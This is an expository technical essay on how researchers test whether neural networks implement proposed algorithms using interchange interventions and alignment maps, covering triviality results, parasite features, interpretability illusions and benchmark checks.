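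That test used new inputs and new swaps, so the map had not simply memorised its training examples. It had probably learned to compare the vectors itself, using the scrambled copy of the input that a random layer preserves.

The algorithm that only stores the first input was harder to align, and its IIA stayed near 50% in trained networks with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues used. On the swaps used for training, a nonlinear map trained on 1.28 million swaps did not exceed 55%, but one trained on 1,000 exceeded 99%. The map therefore seems to have lacked the capacity for the full task. Geiger and colleagues' point about the difficulty of learning alignments applies to this algorithm, but not to the two that compute equalities.

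#### Two algorithms with a known answer

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The input consists of six vectors in three pairs. Let P, Q and R stand for a match in the first, second and third pair. The correct output is given by either of two equivalent formulas:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

An algorithm based on the first formula stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", while one based on the second stores "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues used interchange training to make the second layer of one network hold the first algorithm's variables, and the second layer of another network hold the second algorithm's variables.

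With orthogonal maps, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in that layer. The first network scored about 75% for the other algorithm, and the second scored about 65%. With the more flexible nonlinear maps, both networks scored perfectly or almost perfectly for both algorithms, so the test no longer showed the difference that the researchers had built into the networks.

#### Language models that cannot do the task

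On the name task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. The algorithm answers with the other name.

The experiments used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, of which only the two larger ones learn the task. With nonlinear maps, untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%, so a perfect score on this test did not require any ability to do the task. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before, perhaps because late training had compressed their states into fewer directions and made the names harder to recover.

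The results for the 410-million-parameter model at different stages of training are more informative. The model begins to solve the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequencies and ignoring the context. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. The IIA of orthogonal maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

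Learning a map could also take a long time. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped training the map before the drop would have reported that the algorithm did not fit.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Geiger and colleagues point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem resembles an older argument in the philosophy of mind. On an early view, a physical system implements a computation if we can translate its states into the computation's states so that each physical change corresponds to a computational step. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this view makes implementation trivial.

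For example, a computation might go from state q1 to q2 and back to q1. A rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different physical states, r1, r2 and r3. If we translate r1 and r3 as q1 and r2 as q2, the rock has carried out the computation. For a longer computation, we only need to translate more of the rock's states.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more structure. He argued that a computational state has several components, each of which must correspond to a part of the physical system, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do. The list for the rock fails this requirement because it doesn't specify what would have followed if one part of the rock had been in a different state. An interchange intervention tests claims about what would follow from such a change.

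Geiger and colleagues call the new theorem an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds even under Chalmers's requirement. In the network 5 example, B1 has its own coordinate, and changing that coordinate always has the predicted effect. But the coordinate depends on all four units in an arbitrary way, which the unrestricted definition allows. The earlier triviality argument applied to rocks, whereas the theorem applies only to systems that already give the right outputs and keep their inputs distinct.

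### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues can accept the theorem because they define implementation relative to a class of permitted alignment maps, which they call translations. Under this definition, a network can implement an algorithm relative to all invertible functions but not relative to rotations.

Their circuit in which D1 holds [a1 = a2] and D2 holds the final answer shows how much depends on the class. The translation into the familiar algorithm is

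B1 = D1, B2 = [D1 = D2]

and the way back is

D1 = B1, D2 = [B1 = B2]

Here is the usual swap of B1, with 0,0,1,1 as the base and 1,0,0,1 as the source:

| Run | D1, D2 | B1, B2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Base, with D1 copied directly | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Base, with B1 copied through the translation | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The algorithm predicts 0, and only the swap through the translation gives 0, because translating back also rewrites D2. Such swaps give the predicted answer for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%.

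This translation is far less contrived than the map for network 5. It contains no list of inputs and only swaps the states (0, 0) and (0, 1).

We can also describe the translated interventions as changes to the circuit's rules. To set B1 to 1, we fix D1 at 1 and replace D2's four-bit rule with [a3 = a4]. To set B1 to 0, we fix D1 at 0 and replace D2's rule with [a3 ≠ a4]. Geiger and colleagues call any such operation on a causal model an interventional. Interventionals that come from a translation always combine as ordinary interventions do. For example, setting B1 and then B2 gives the same result as setting B2 and then B1.

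They are inclined to accept even unrestricted maps because the translated interventions give full control of the system and let researchers answer every question about what would happen under the algorithm's interventions. But a true claim of implementation may still explain very little. Researchers have therefore proposed several limits on the maps to make such claims more useful in practice.

### Linear maps only

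Requiring the alignment map to be linear rules out the translation of the D1 and D2 circuit, since no linear map can make the circuit's test for B1 succeed. Orthogonal maps also distinguished the two algorithms in the experiment with three pairs. One reason to expect the restriction to linear maps to suit real networks is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily read a variable that has a linear code.

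But networks don't have to use linear codes. The small recurrent networks that store sequences at shrinking scales would fail a strictly linear test even though they use the stored symbols. Sutter and colleagues also admit that they have only an intuition, and no formal justification, for trusting the orthogonal results for Pythia more. Orthogonal maps sometimes gave an IIA above the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

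Linear maps can also create a connection that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a layer with one direction that separates two kinds of input and another that changes the output when a researcher pushes the state along it. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions into one apparent variable, even if the directions have no causal relation in the network. The proof requires the two kinds of input to be far enough apart compared with the variation within each.

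They showed this in Pythia-1b with a deliberately absurd rule that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had some effect but did not align the rule consistently. Requiring a linear map therefore rules out the lookup table in the theorem's proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable.

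### Simple maps only

A limit on the map's complexity would allow some nonlinear codes while excluding long lists of special cases. The Pythia results give some support for such a limit. A nearly perfect score required a map with at least four layers before training, but one layer was enough after training.

It is hard to decide how complex to let the alignment map be. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem with an earlier debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a layer's activations. A complex probe may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, or scoring probes by how briefly one can describe them, but never agreed on a solution.

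The D1 and D2 circuit shows why a fixed limit on the map's complexity isn't enough. Its map makes a single comparison, which any reasonable limit would allow, but the algorithm being tested has only three comparisons, so the map supplies a third of them. Researchers should therefore judge a map's complexity relative to the algorithm's. One comparison would add little to an algorithm with a thousand steps, though it could still be the step being tested.

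The complexity of an alignment map also depends on the coordinates we start from. A complicated recoding of a layer can turn a simple map into a complicated one. Limiting complexity, like any other restriction on the map, therefore makes the conclusion depend on some changes in wiring.

### Natural interventions only

Another approach is to restrict swaps, for example by requiring each one to leave the layer in a state that some ordinary input produces. The proof of the theorem no longer works under this requirement. In the network 5 example, the ordinary states already have their own codes, so every mixed code has to represent a state like (0.5, 0, 0, 0), which no input produces.

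The D1 and D2 circuit also satisfies this rule. Its swap ended in the state (0, 0), which the input 1,0,0,0 produces without a swap. All four combinations of D1 and D2 occur on some input, so no swap can produce a state outside the usual range. Only the operation seems unnatural, because it changes D2 in order to change B1.

The rule can also be too strict. If a network has many possible inputs, some combinations of two variables may never have occurred in it, even if it would handle them correctly. *Parasite Features* reports that Grant and co-workers therefore distinguish two kinds of departure from a network's usual states. Harmless departures involve only directions that don't affect later layers, while pernicious ones push the network into states outside its normal range. In the same paper, Sutter and colleagues add that a spurious swap may end in a state that the network does reach,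 but only from inputs other than those being tested.

Some philosophers would instead require the swapped part to represent the variable. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for representing a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. D1 carries information about the first pair but fails the second condition because the circuit never uses D1. Geiger and colleagues reply that the part that represents the variable need not be a set of states like D1. It can be the whole operation that sets B1, which does affect the answer in the right way. The requirement therefore excludes the circuit only if we have already decided what can count as a part.

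### Maps that work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues answer that the choice of maps depends on what we want to predict. Researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour, have only a rough description of the task, and want to know what the system will do after further training.

Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, the ability should extend to a pair of arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, the part that holds B2 represents sameness only within a limited range. For networks, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and co-workers, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Knowing where the variables were helped to predict how the models would answer unfamiliar versions of a question.

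An experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows how useful this limit can be. In their main test on the name task, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names, and the results did not separate a model that had learned the task from one that had not. When they used separate sets of names, even complex maps gave a low IIA on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100% and orthogonal maps scored fairly high.

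Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every misleading map, however. The map for the untrained same/different networks exceeded 80% on vectors that weren't used to train it, and the nonlinear maps for the three-pair task matched the wrong algorithm on new swaps. Such a test catches a map that has memorised names, but a map can still pass if it has learned to carry out the algorithm itself.

The D1 and D2 circuit passes too. As long as D1 correctly compares the first pair and D2 gives the right answer, B2 = [D1 = D2] is correct for any kind of object. The two accounts differ only if the circuit changes. Suppose D1 starts to treat 1,1 as a difference, while D2's rule stays the same. On the input 1,1,0,0, the familiar algorithm with this mistake would have B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, and so answer 0. The circuit still answers 1, because its output depends only on D2. In the translated description, B2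 has also become 0, although the second pair has not changed, and the two errors cancel. Anyone who wants to use the algorithm to predict the effects of damage or further training therefore has a reason to reject this translation, even though it works on every input.

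## Can a restricted alignment pass for the wrong reason?

A researcher can restrict the alignment map to whole units, rotations or linear maps and still get a high IIA for a variable that the network doesn't use. Sometimes the cause is the inputs rather than the map, because they vary too little for the researcher to tell two variables apart.

### Quantities that always agree

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2. Two hidden units copy them, so x3 = x1 and x4 = x2, and the output x5 copies x3. Only x1 affects the output. The only permitted inputs are 0,0 and 1,1. The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2.

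The natural alignment assigns Y1 to x1, Y2 to x3 and Y3 to x5, but the commuting condition also holds if we assign Y1 to x2 instead. On the input 0,0, setting x3 to 1 puts the five units in the state 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, which translates into Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1. Setting Y2 to 1 in the high-level model gives the same values, and the other cases also agree. The second alignment passes even though it implies that x2 determines the output. On the input 1,0, this alignment would predict 0, while the network outputs 1. The test does not detect this mistake because it intervenes only on the hidden variable, and changing x2 alone would produce a forbidden input.

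The same thing can happen to a hidden variable. In network 4, u records whether a1 equals a3, and swapping it gave an IIA of 50% for B1. But if a researcher uses only the eight inputs where a2 equals a3, u always equals B1 and v always equals B2. All 64 combinations of base and source then match the prediction, so the IIA is 100%.

We could attach a condition to the explanation, such as "when a2 equals a3". Every explanation needs such a limit, since we can always build a network that behaves differently outside the tested inputs. The condition makes the predictions correct, but the account of the mechanism is still wrong. Network 4 compares a1 with a3 even on these eight inputs, and someone who believed that u compared a1 with a2 would look for a connection from a2 that doesn't exist.

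### An inert direction and a dormant one

More varied inputs don't prevent every misleading pass. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a swap that changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Unit h3 carries x to the output. Unit h1 also holds x but is disconnected, meaning no value of h1 can change the output. Unit h2 is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input, though any other value would change the output.

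Suppose a researcher swaps the direction midway between h1 and h2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The two hidden states, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1), so y = 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's output. The swap works for every pair of numbers, just as a swap of h3 does. But it works by turning a difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, into a change in h2, which never changes in normal use. If the researcher swaps h1 and h2 together, the state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

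The cancelling units e and f from the lesion example have the same structure. Both copy a1, so their sum varies but doesn't affect the answer, while their difference would affect it but is always 0. Swapping e alone can make their difference nonzero and change the answer, even without a rotation.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the name task. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the model's running total, and that later heads read it from there. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the running total after that layer. The table shows how much of the margin between the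 right and the wrong name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researcher swaps | MLP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its inert part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on its output. Most of the effect of the direction learned in the MLP depended on its component in those inert dimensions, and swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly favoured the right name. For the direction learned in the residual stream, removing the component that the main name heads don't read made little difference.

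They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between a part that writes a variable and a part that reads it, whether or not the MLP uses that variable.

Directions learned for pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way. A swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not after the researchers removed the direction's inert part. They also showed that such a swap is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This may explain why editing facts has worked in layers that don't seem to store them.

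### Does an inert part make a swap misleading?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objects to the word "illusion". It mainly argues that removing the inert part can also make a correct answer look wrong. In the toy network, h3 is clearly the right unit to swap. But its direction also has an inert part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so it keeps 20% of its effect.

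This calculation omits a rescaling step. Without it, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it would do better on the check than h3. Makelov and colleagues rescale what is left of each direction to full length before swapping it, and in the toy network both directions then keep their whole effect. (The *Reply* mentions the rescaling but incorrectly says that it would weaken h3's result further.) Neither version of the check can identify the right direction here, because a network with one output has only one direction that isn't inert. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions remain, so the check is more informative.

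The argument is still right in general that an inert part is no reason for suspicion by itself. Inputs can vary a layer's state in directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have an inert part. The better evidence against the MLP direction is how much of its effect disappears without that part, along with the fact that swapping the whole MLP doesn't produce the effect at all.

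The two sides also disagree about whether the MLP direction passed a test at all. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running total. The *Reply* treats 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The *Reply*'s criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts, so it matches the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer" and may not work for any other fact.

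Researchers also disagree about which description of the network is correct. The toy network can also be described as computing x − x + x, with two extra copies of x that normally cancel. In that description, the midway direction holds a real copy of x, and the swap works because it changes that copy without changing its opposite. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network can't settle this, since a rotation of its three units gives the midway direction the role of h3. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's units with the running total. They argue that the boundaries between such components are natural because the components do different kinds of work, and that strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another. The result with random weights supports their argument, because random weights can't have learned a pair of opposed signals about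 the order of names.

### States that no input produces

The toy swap left the network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such departures are common. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, taking the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) and the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. Swaps are certain to stay within the ordinary states only if those states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. The paper also reports measured departures for three common methods, including a version of DAS applied to a seven-billion-parameter language model.

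In the state (3, 2, 1), the unusual value of h1 relative to h3 is a harmless departure because it doesn't affect the output, but the value of h2 is a harmful one because it does.

A harmful departure activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small ReLU network with two classes and a hidden unit that is 0 on all ordinary states. They add the average difference between the classes to one of the class B states. The network then outputs A, as intended, but only because the hidden unit has become active. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state gives A in one context and C in another, although no ordinary state gives C in either. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss this side effect.

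Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. An unusual route to the output may be acceptable if the aim is to control that output, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally computes. Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying harmful departures, so they try to reduce all of them. While learning the alignment map, they penalise the distance between a swapped state and the average of ordinary states that should have the same variable values. In a synthetic test, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of departure from 0.032 to 0.007 while keeping IIA above 99%. Maps with smaller departures also tended to work better on classes not used to learn them.

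### Parasite features

An alignment can pass for the wrong reason even when the interventions stay close to the network's ordinary states. The gender rule that Sutter and colleagues tested on Pythia in *Parasite Features*, for example, joins a direction that separates two kinds of input to one that steers the output, although the network does not use the first to set the second. They call such an apparent variable a parasite feature.

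Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses singular or plural verbs correctly. We add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Suppose another coordinate controls the number of the verb, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. If this coordinate is −0.5 for every singular subject, the state for "the man" is (−1, −0.5) and the state for "the woman" is (1, −0.5).

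Now test the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. We swap the direction at 45 degrees to both coordinates. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the states differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along the 45-degree line is (1, 1), so the swapped state is (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. All the subjects are singular in the four possible cases:

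| Base | Source | State after the swap | Verb | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | (−1, −0.5) | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine | Feminine | (0, 0.5) | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (0, −1.5) | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | (1, −0.5) | Singular | Plural |

The swap succeeds whenever the genders differ, even though the model never uses the gender neuron. If we swap both coordinates in full, the verb stays singular in all four cases.

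This resembles the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, but the steering coordinate is not dormant, because ordinary plural subjects give it positive values. In a real model, the gender direction need not be inert either, since the choice between "he" and "she" depends on gender. Removing inert parts might then leave the effect intact, and the swapped state might be close to states the model reaches on other inputs.

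#### What the theorem requires

With any invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction along which the swap reads a difference, and w is the direction along which it writes the change. The only restriction is that r · w = 1. With a rotation, r and w must be the same. Other linear maps can use different directions. Researchers need such maps if the verdict is to hold under every linear recoding, but the same freedom lets a map connect gender to verb number.

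Let d be the direction that separates the two kinds of input and s the direction that steers the output, and take them to be perpendicular for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues choose r = d and w = d + λs. The swap then moves the state along s by λ times the difference along d. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Measured from a suitable midpoint, every state of one kind lies above δ_d along d, and every state of the other kind lies below −δ_d.
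2. The output follows one behaviour whenever the coordinate along s is above δ_s, and the other whenever it is below −δ_s.
3. There is a value of λ that satisfies (M + δ_s) / (2δ_d) < λ < G / W.

M is the largest size of the steering coordinate on ordinary inputs, and G is the smallest distance between that size and δ_s. W is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same kind. If the two inputs in a swap are of different kinds, the swap moves the state by more than 2δ_d·λ, enough to cross to the required side. If they are of the same kind, it moves the state by at most W·λ, too little to cross a threshold. The full theorem also covers directions that aren't perpendicular, as long as they aren't parallel.

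Suppose the gender values vary by less than 0.1 around −1 and +1, and the verb's number is settled once its coordinate is more than 0.25 from zero. Then δ_d = 0.9, δ_s = 0.25, M = 0.5, G = 0.25 and W is less than 0.2. Any λ between about 0.42 and 1.25 works. The 45-degree swap has a strength of 0.5, the most that a rotation can achieve with perpendicular directions. A rotation therefore succeeds only if the lower limit is below 0.5, which requires δ_d > M + δ_s. This is the main condition of Sutter and colleagues' stricter theorem for rotations.

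The theorem is stated too broadly for pairs of the same kind. Its proof shows that swaps between them leave the network's output unchanged. That matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer, which it doesn't in the last row of the table. No map can correct this row, because when the base and the source are the same sentence, swapping any coordinate returns the original state, and the model still outputs "the woman is". The theorem also needs the condition that the network already gives the algorithm's answers.

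### Gender and verb number in Pythia

For Pythia-1b, Sutter and colleagues used a map that consisted of a rotation followed by a linear change of two coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Gender influenced the verb most strongly in layer 4.

The training labels marked pairs with the same gender as "no change", although the rule predicts a plural verb for two feminine subjects. The experiment therefore shows that differences in gender can be made to control the verb, but not that Pythia satisfies the whole rule.

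They repeated the test on two other models and measured how much the swap increased the odds of the verb form the rule required. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, a rotation multiplied these odds by about 8 on average, while the more flexible map multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations may sometimes find parasite features too. These changes in the odds don't show how often the plural became more likely than the singular.

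A separate experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The map let the topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model called the review positive or negative. On average, the swap made the required label about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. None of the nouns or adjectives in the test sentences appeared in training, so testing on new words did not expose the false variable.

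### The carry in two-digit addition

A parasite feature is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm is plausible, as in two-digit addition, than when it is implausible, as in the claim that gender determines verb number. The high-level model of addition adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the base's answer from 91 to 81.

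Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems, but the benchmark *MIB* had found that rotations could not align it with the carry variable. Sutter and colleagues found an alignment that worked well, especially in layer 20, by adding a linear change of two coordinates after the rotation. Since the model adds correctly, swaps between problems with the same carry should not change the answer, so the gap in the theorem doesn't affect this case.

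To check whether the alignment was genuine, the researchers trained maps to make the carry add or subtract a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. For every number, at least 96.6% of the swaps succeeded. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 3 to the total, yet maps can be trained to make the carry do this, so a map that makes it add 10 is little evidence that the alignment is genuine.

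They also moved problems to different points in the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry occupied separate places along one diagonal, but moving a problem to either place left its answer unchanged. The answer changed by 10 only when they moved the problem far enough along the other diagonal. For comparison, they learned a map for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia, where singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

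Finally, they deleted the two-dimensional subspace by setting the state's component in it to zero. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported variation of 0.13 points. If the learned subspace had been Llama's only source of the carry, the deletion would have made it treat every problem alike. Roughly half of its answers should then have been wrong, because 45% of problems have a carry when all ones digits are equally common. The loss was slightly larger than for random subspaces, but far too small for the learned subspace to be the only source of the carry.

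The lesion therefore shows that the swap can control the answer through a subspace that the model hardly needs, but it doesn't show that the subspace is unused. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, later components may compensate for a deletion, as in self-repair. A perfect swap and a harmless lesion can also occur together when the network uses a variable but stores copies of it. Suppose a network holds B1 in three units, each +1 for a match and −1 for a difference, and reads the sign of their sum. Swapping two of the units always sets B1 to the source's value, because their sum outweighs the third. Deleting the same two causes no errors, because the third still gives the correct sign.

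The map of the plane helps distinguish these explanations. In the network with three copies, giving two units their ordinary values from another input reverses B1. In Llama, moving a problem without a carry to where problems with a carry normally lie had no effect. The learned swap had to push in a different direction, as it would if it relied on a parasite feature. The subspace could still hold a weak copy of the carry that stronger copies normally outweigh, but the high score would then overstate its role. The results also don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama, in another layer or in a nonlinear code.

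## Which further checks tell a real alignment from an accidental one?

The carry alignment in Llama passed the interchange test, and only further experiments gave reason to doubt it. Researchers have several such checks, and each detects a different kind of error.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

In a control task, the researcher runs the same search with a target that the network can't plausibly implement. If the search succeeds anyway, its success on the real target is weak evidence. Making Llama's carry add 3 instead of 10 was a control task.

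In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied this idea, borrowed from research on probes, to 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models. In one task, the subject's gender determines whether the next word should be "he" or "she". They swapped a single direction between two sentences whose subjects differed in gender, and measured how far the odds moved towards the source sentence's pronoun. In the control version, they searched for a direction that would produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table gives average results for the largest model, on a logarithmic scale.

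| How they found the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Selectivity can exceed the effect if a swap pushes the arbitrary words the wrong way. DAS had by far the largest effect but was less selective than the probe. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from being fitted to the model's outputs during training. A probe is trained only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. In Pythia-1b, the two methods largely identified the same words and layers as most important, and fitting to the outputs can't easily explain that agreement.

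A real alignment may also get a high control score. A direction that really carries gender separates the sentences, so a search may connect it to "dog" and "give" too. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing search methods than for judging a single alignment.

Another baseline is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. DAS had some effect even on an untrained Pythia-1b. This baseline exposes maps that do the computation themselves, but it can miss an accidental alignment that relies on something created by training. The carry alignment, for example, relied on a direction along which Llama's answers change by 10.

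### Side effects on other variables

A swap may change other variables along with the target. In the same/different task, the interchange test already penalises this, because the answer depends on both variables. A swap that replaces B2 along with B1 produces the source's answer, for an IIA of 50%. But the correct completion of "Paris is in the continent of" depends on only one attribute of Paris, so replacing the model's whole state for Paris with its state for Tokyo could also produce "Asia".

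Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore measure both cause and isolation. The cause score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value, and the isolation score is the share that leave answers about other attributes unchanged. The overall score is their average. For example, after a successful swap of the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. The test uses either new entities or new wordings, so a map can't succeed by memorising examples.

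On Llama2-7B, swapping the whole state scored 40.5% for new entities and 39.5% for new wordings. DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%, and a version of DAS trained on both requirements scored 60.1% and 65.6%. These results are more modest than they look, because if the model answers the original questions correctly, a swap that did nothing would get a perfect isolation score and therefore at least 50% overall.

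None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. But if the model infers the language from the country, correctly swapping the country should also change the language, and the isolation score would count that as an error. Researchers therefore have to decide which attributes depend on one another before treating a side effect as a fault. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same two measures to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's state as a large set of rarely active features.

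### Margins between rival algorithms

A single interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score doesn't show whether another algorithm would have scored just as well. To find out, the researcher runs the same search for several algorithms that give the same outputs when there is no intervention, keeping the layer, inputs and class of maps fixed. The researcher then reports the difference in IIA between the best and second-best algorithms.

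To show what this adds, the table gives the highest possible IIA in the first hidden layer of the hand-built networks for the three ways of pairing the bits.

| Network | [a1 = a2] | [a1 = a3] | [a1 = a4] | Margin for [a1 = a2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, which compares a1 with a2 | 100% | 53% | 53% | 47 points |
| 5, which counts ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The 53% limit holds for any alignment map, for the same reason as in network 4. Both networks get a perfect score for the familiar algorithm, but only network 1 has a margin. In the earlier experiment with three pairs of vectors, orthogonal maps gave margins of about 25 and 35 points, but flexible maps gave almost none.

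Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the answer an algorithm predicts after a swap, so only swaps for which rival algorithms predict different answers can distinguish them. *MIB* includes source inputs chosen for this purpose. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the swapped part holds the position of the correct option, the model should answer A. If it holds the correct label itself, the model should answer D. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays C.

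A margin can't rule out an algorithm that nobody tested. There may also be no margin between an algorithm and a coarser version of it, since both can be correct.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can also test the alignment search on networks whose algorithm they know. The search is too weak if it misses the variable in a network that contains it, and too permissive if it finds the variable in a network that runs a rival algorithm.

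One way to make such networks is interchange intervention training, which reverses DAS. The researcher first chooses which units should hold each variable, then uses gradient descent to change the network's weights until swapping those units gives the predicted answers. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, provides networks with known circuits, and *MIB* includes a similar network for the name task.

The most direct way to find the important connections is to patch each one separately and rank them by their exact effects. On that network, this method scored 0.28 at identifying the true circuit, where guessing scores 0.5. But on the name task in GPT-2, it found circuits that matched the model's behaviour better than those of any other method tested. *MIB* suggests two reasons for this difference: the researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples, and the effects of single connections may not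 predict their combined effect. With only one known network, the cause is unclear. Still, the contrast is a reason not to judge a method only by how well its circuits reproduce behaviour.

Interchange training forces a network to store each variable in a form that swaps can detect, so an alignment method that passes a test on such a network could still miss the same variable in an ordinary one. Compiled transformers avoid this circularity, but they may encode their variables more simply than trained networks do.

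### Scores on a shared benchmark

In the variable track of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, researchers submit an alignment map, its inverse and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. The benchmark tests these on fixed pairs of inputs and leaves out any that the model answers wrongly. The table gives IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, as reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The last column gives the better result from one team's two extensions of DAS.

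| Variable | Whole state | DAS | Extended DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the correct option | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the correct option | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| City's continent | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| City's country | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| City's language | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| Carry in addition | 45% | 65% | 65% |

The first column gives a baseline. A perfect score for the label is weak evidence of a real alignment, because swapping the whole state in some layer does equally well. The score for the position is stronger evidence, because DAS beats the whole-state swap by 23 points. For the three city attributes, half of the questions are about a different attribute, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50%.

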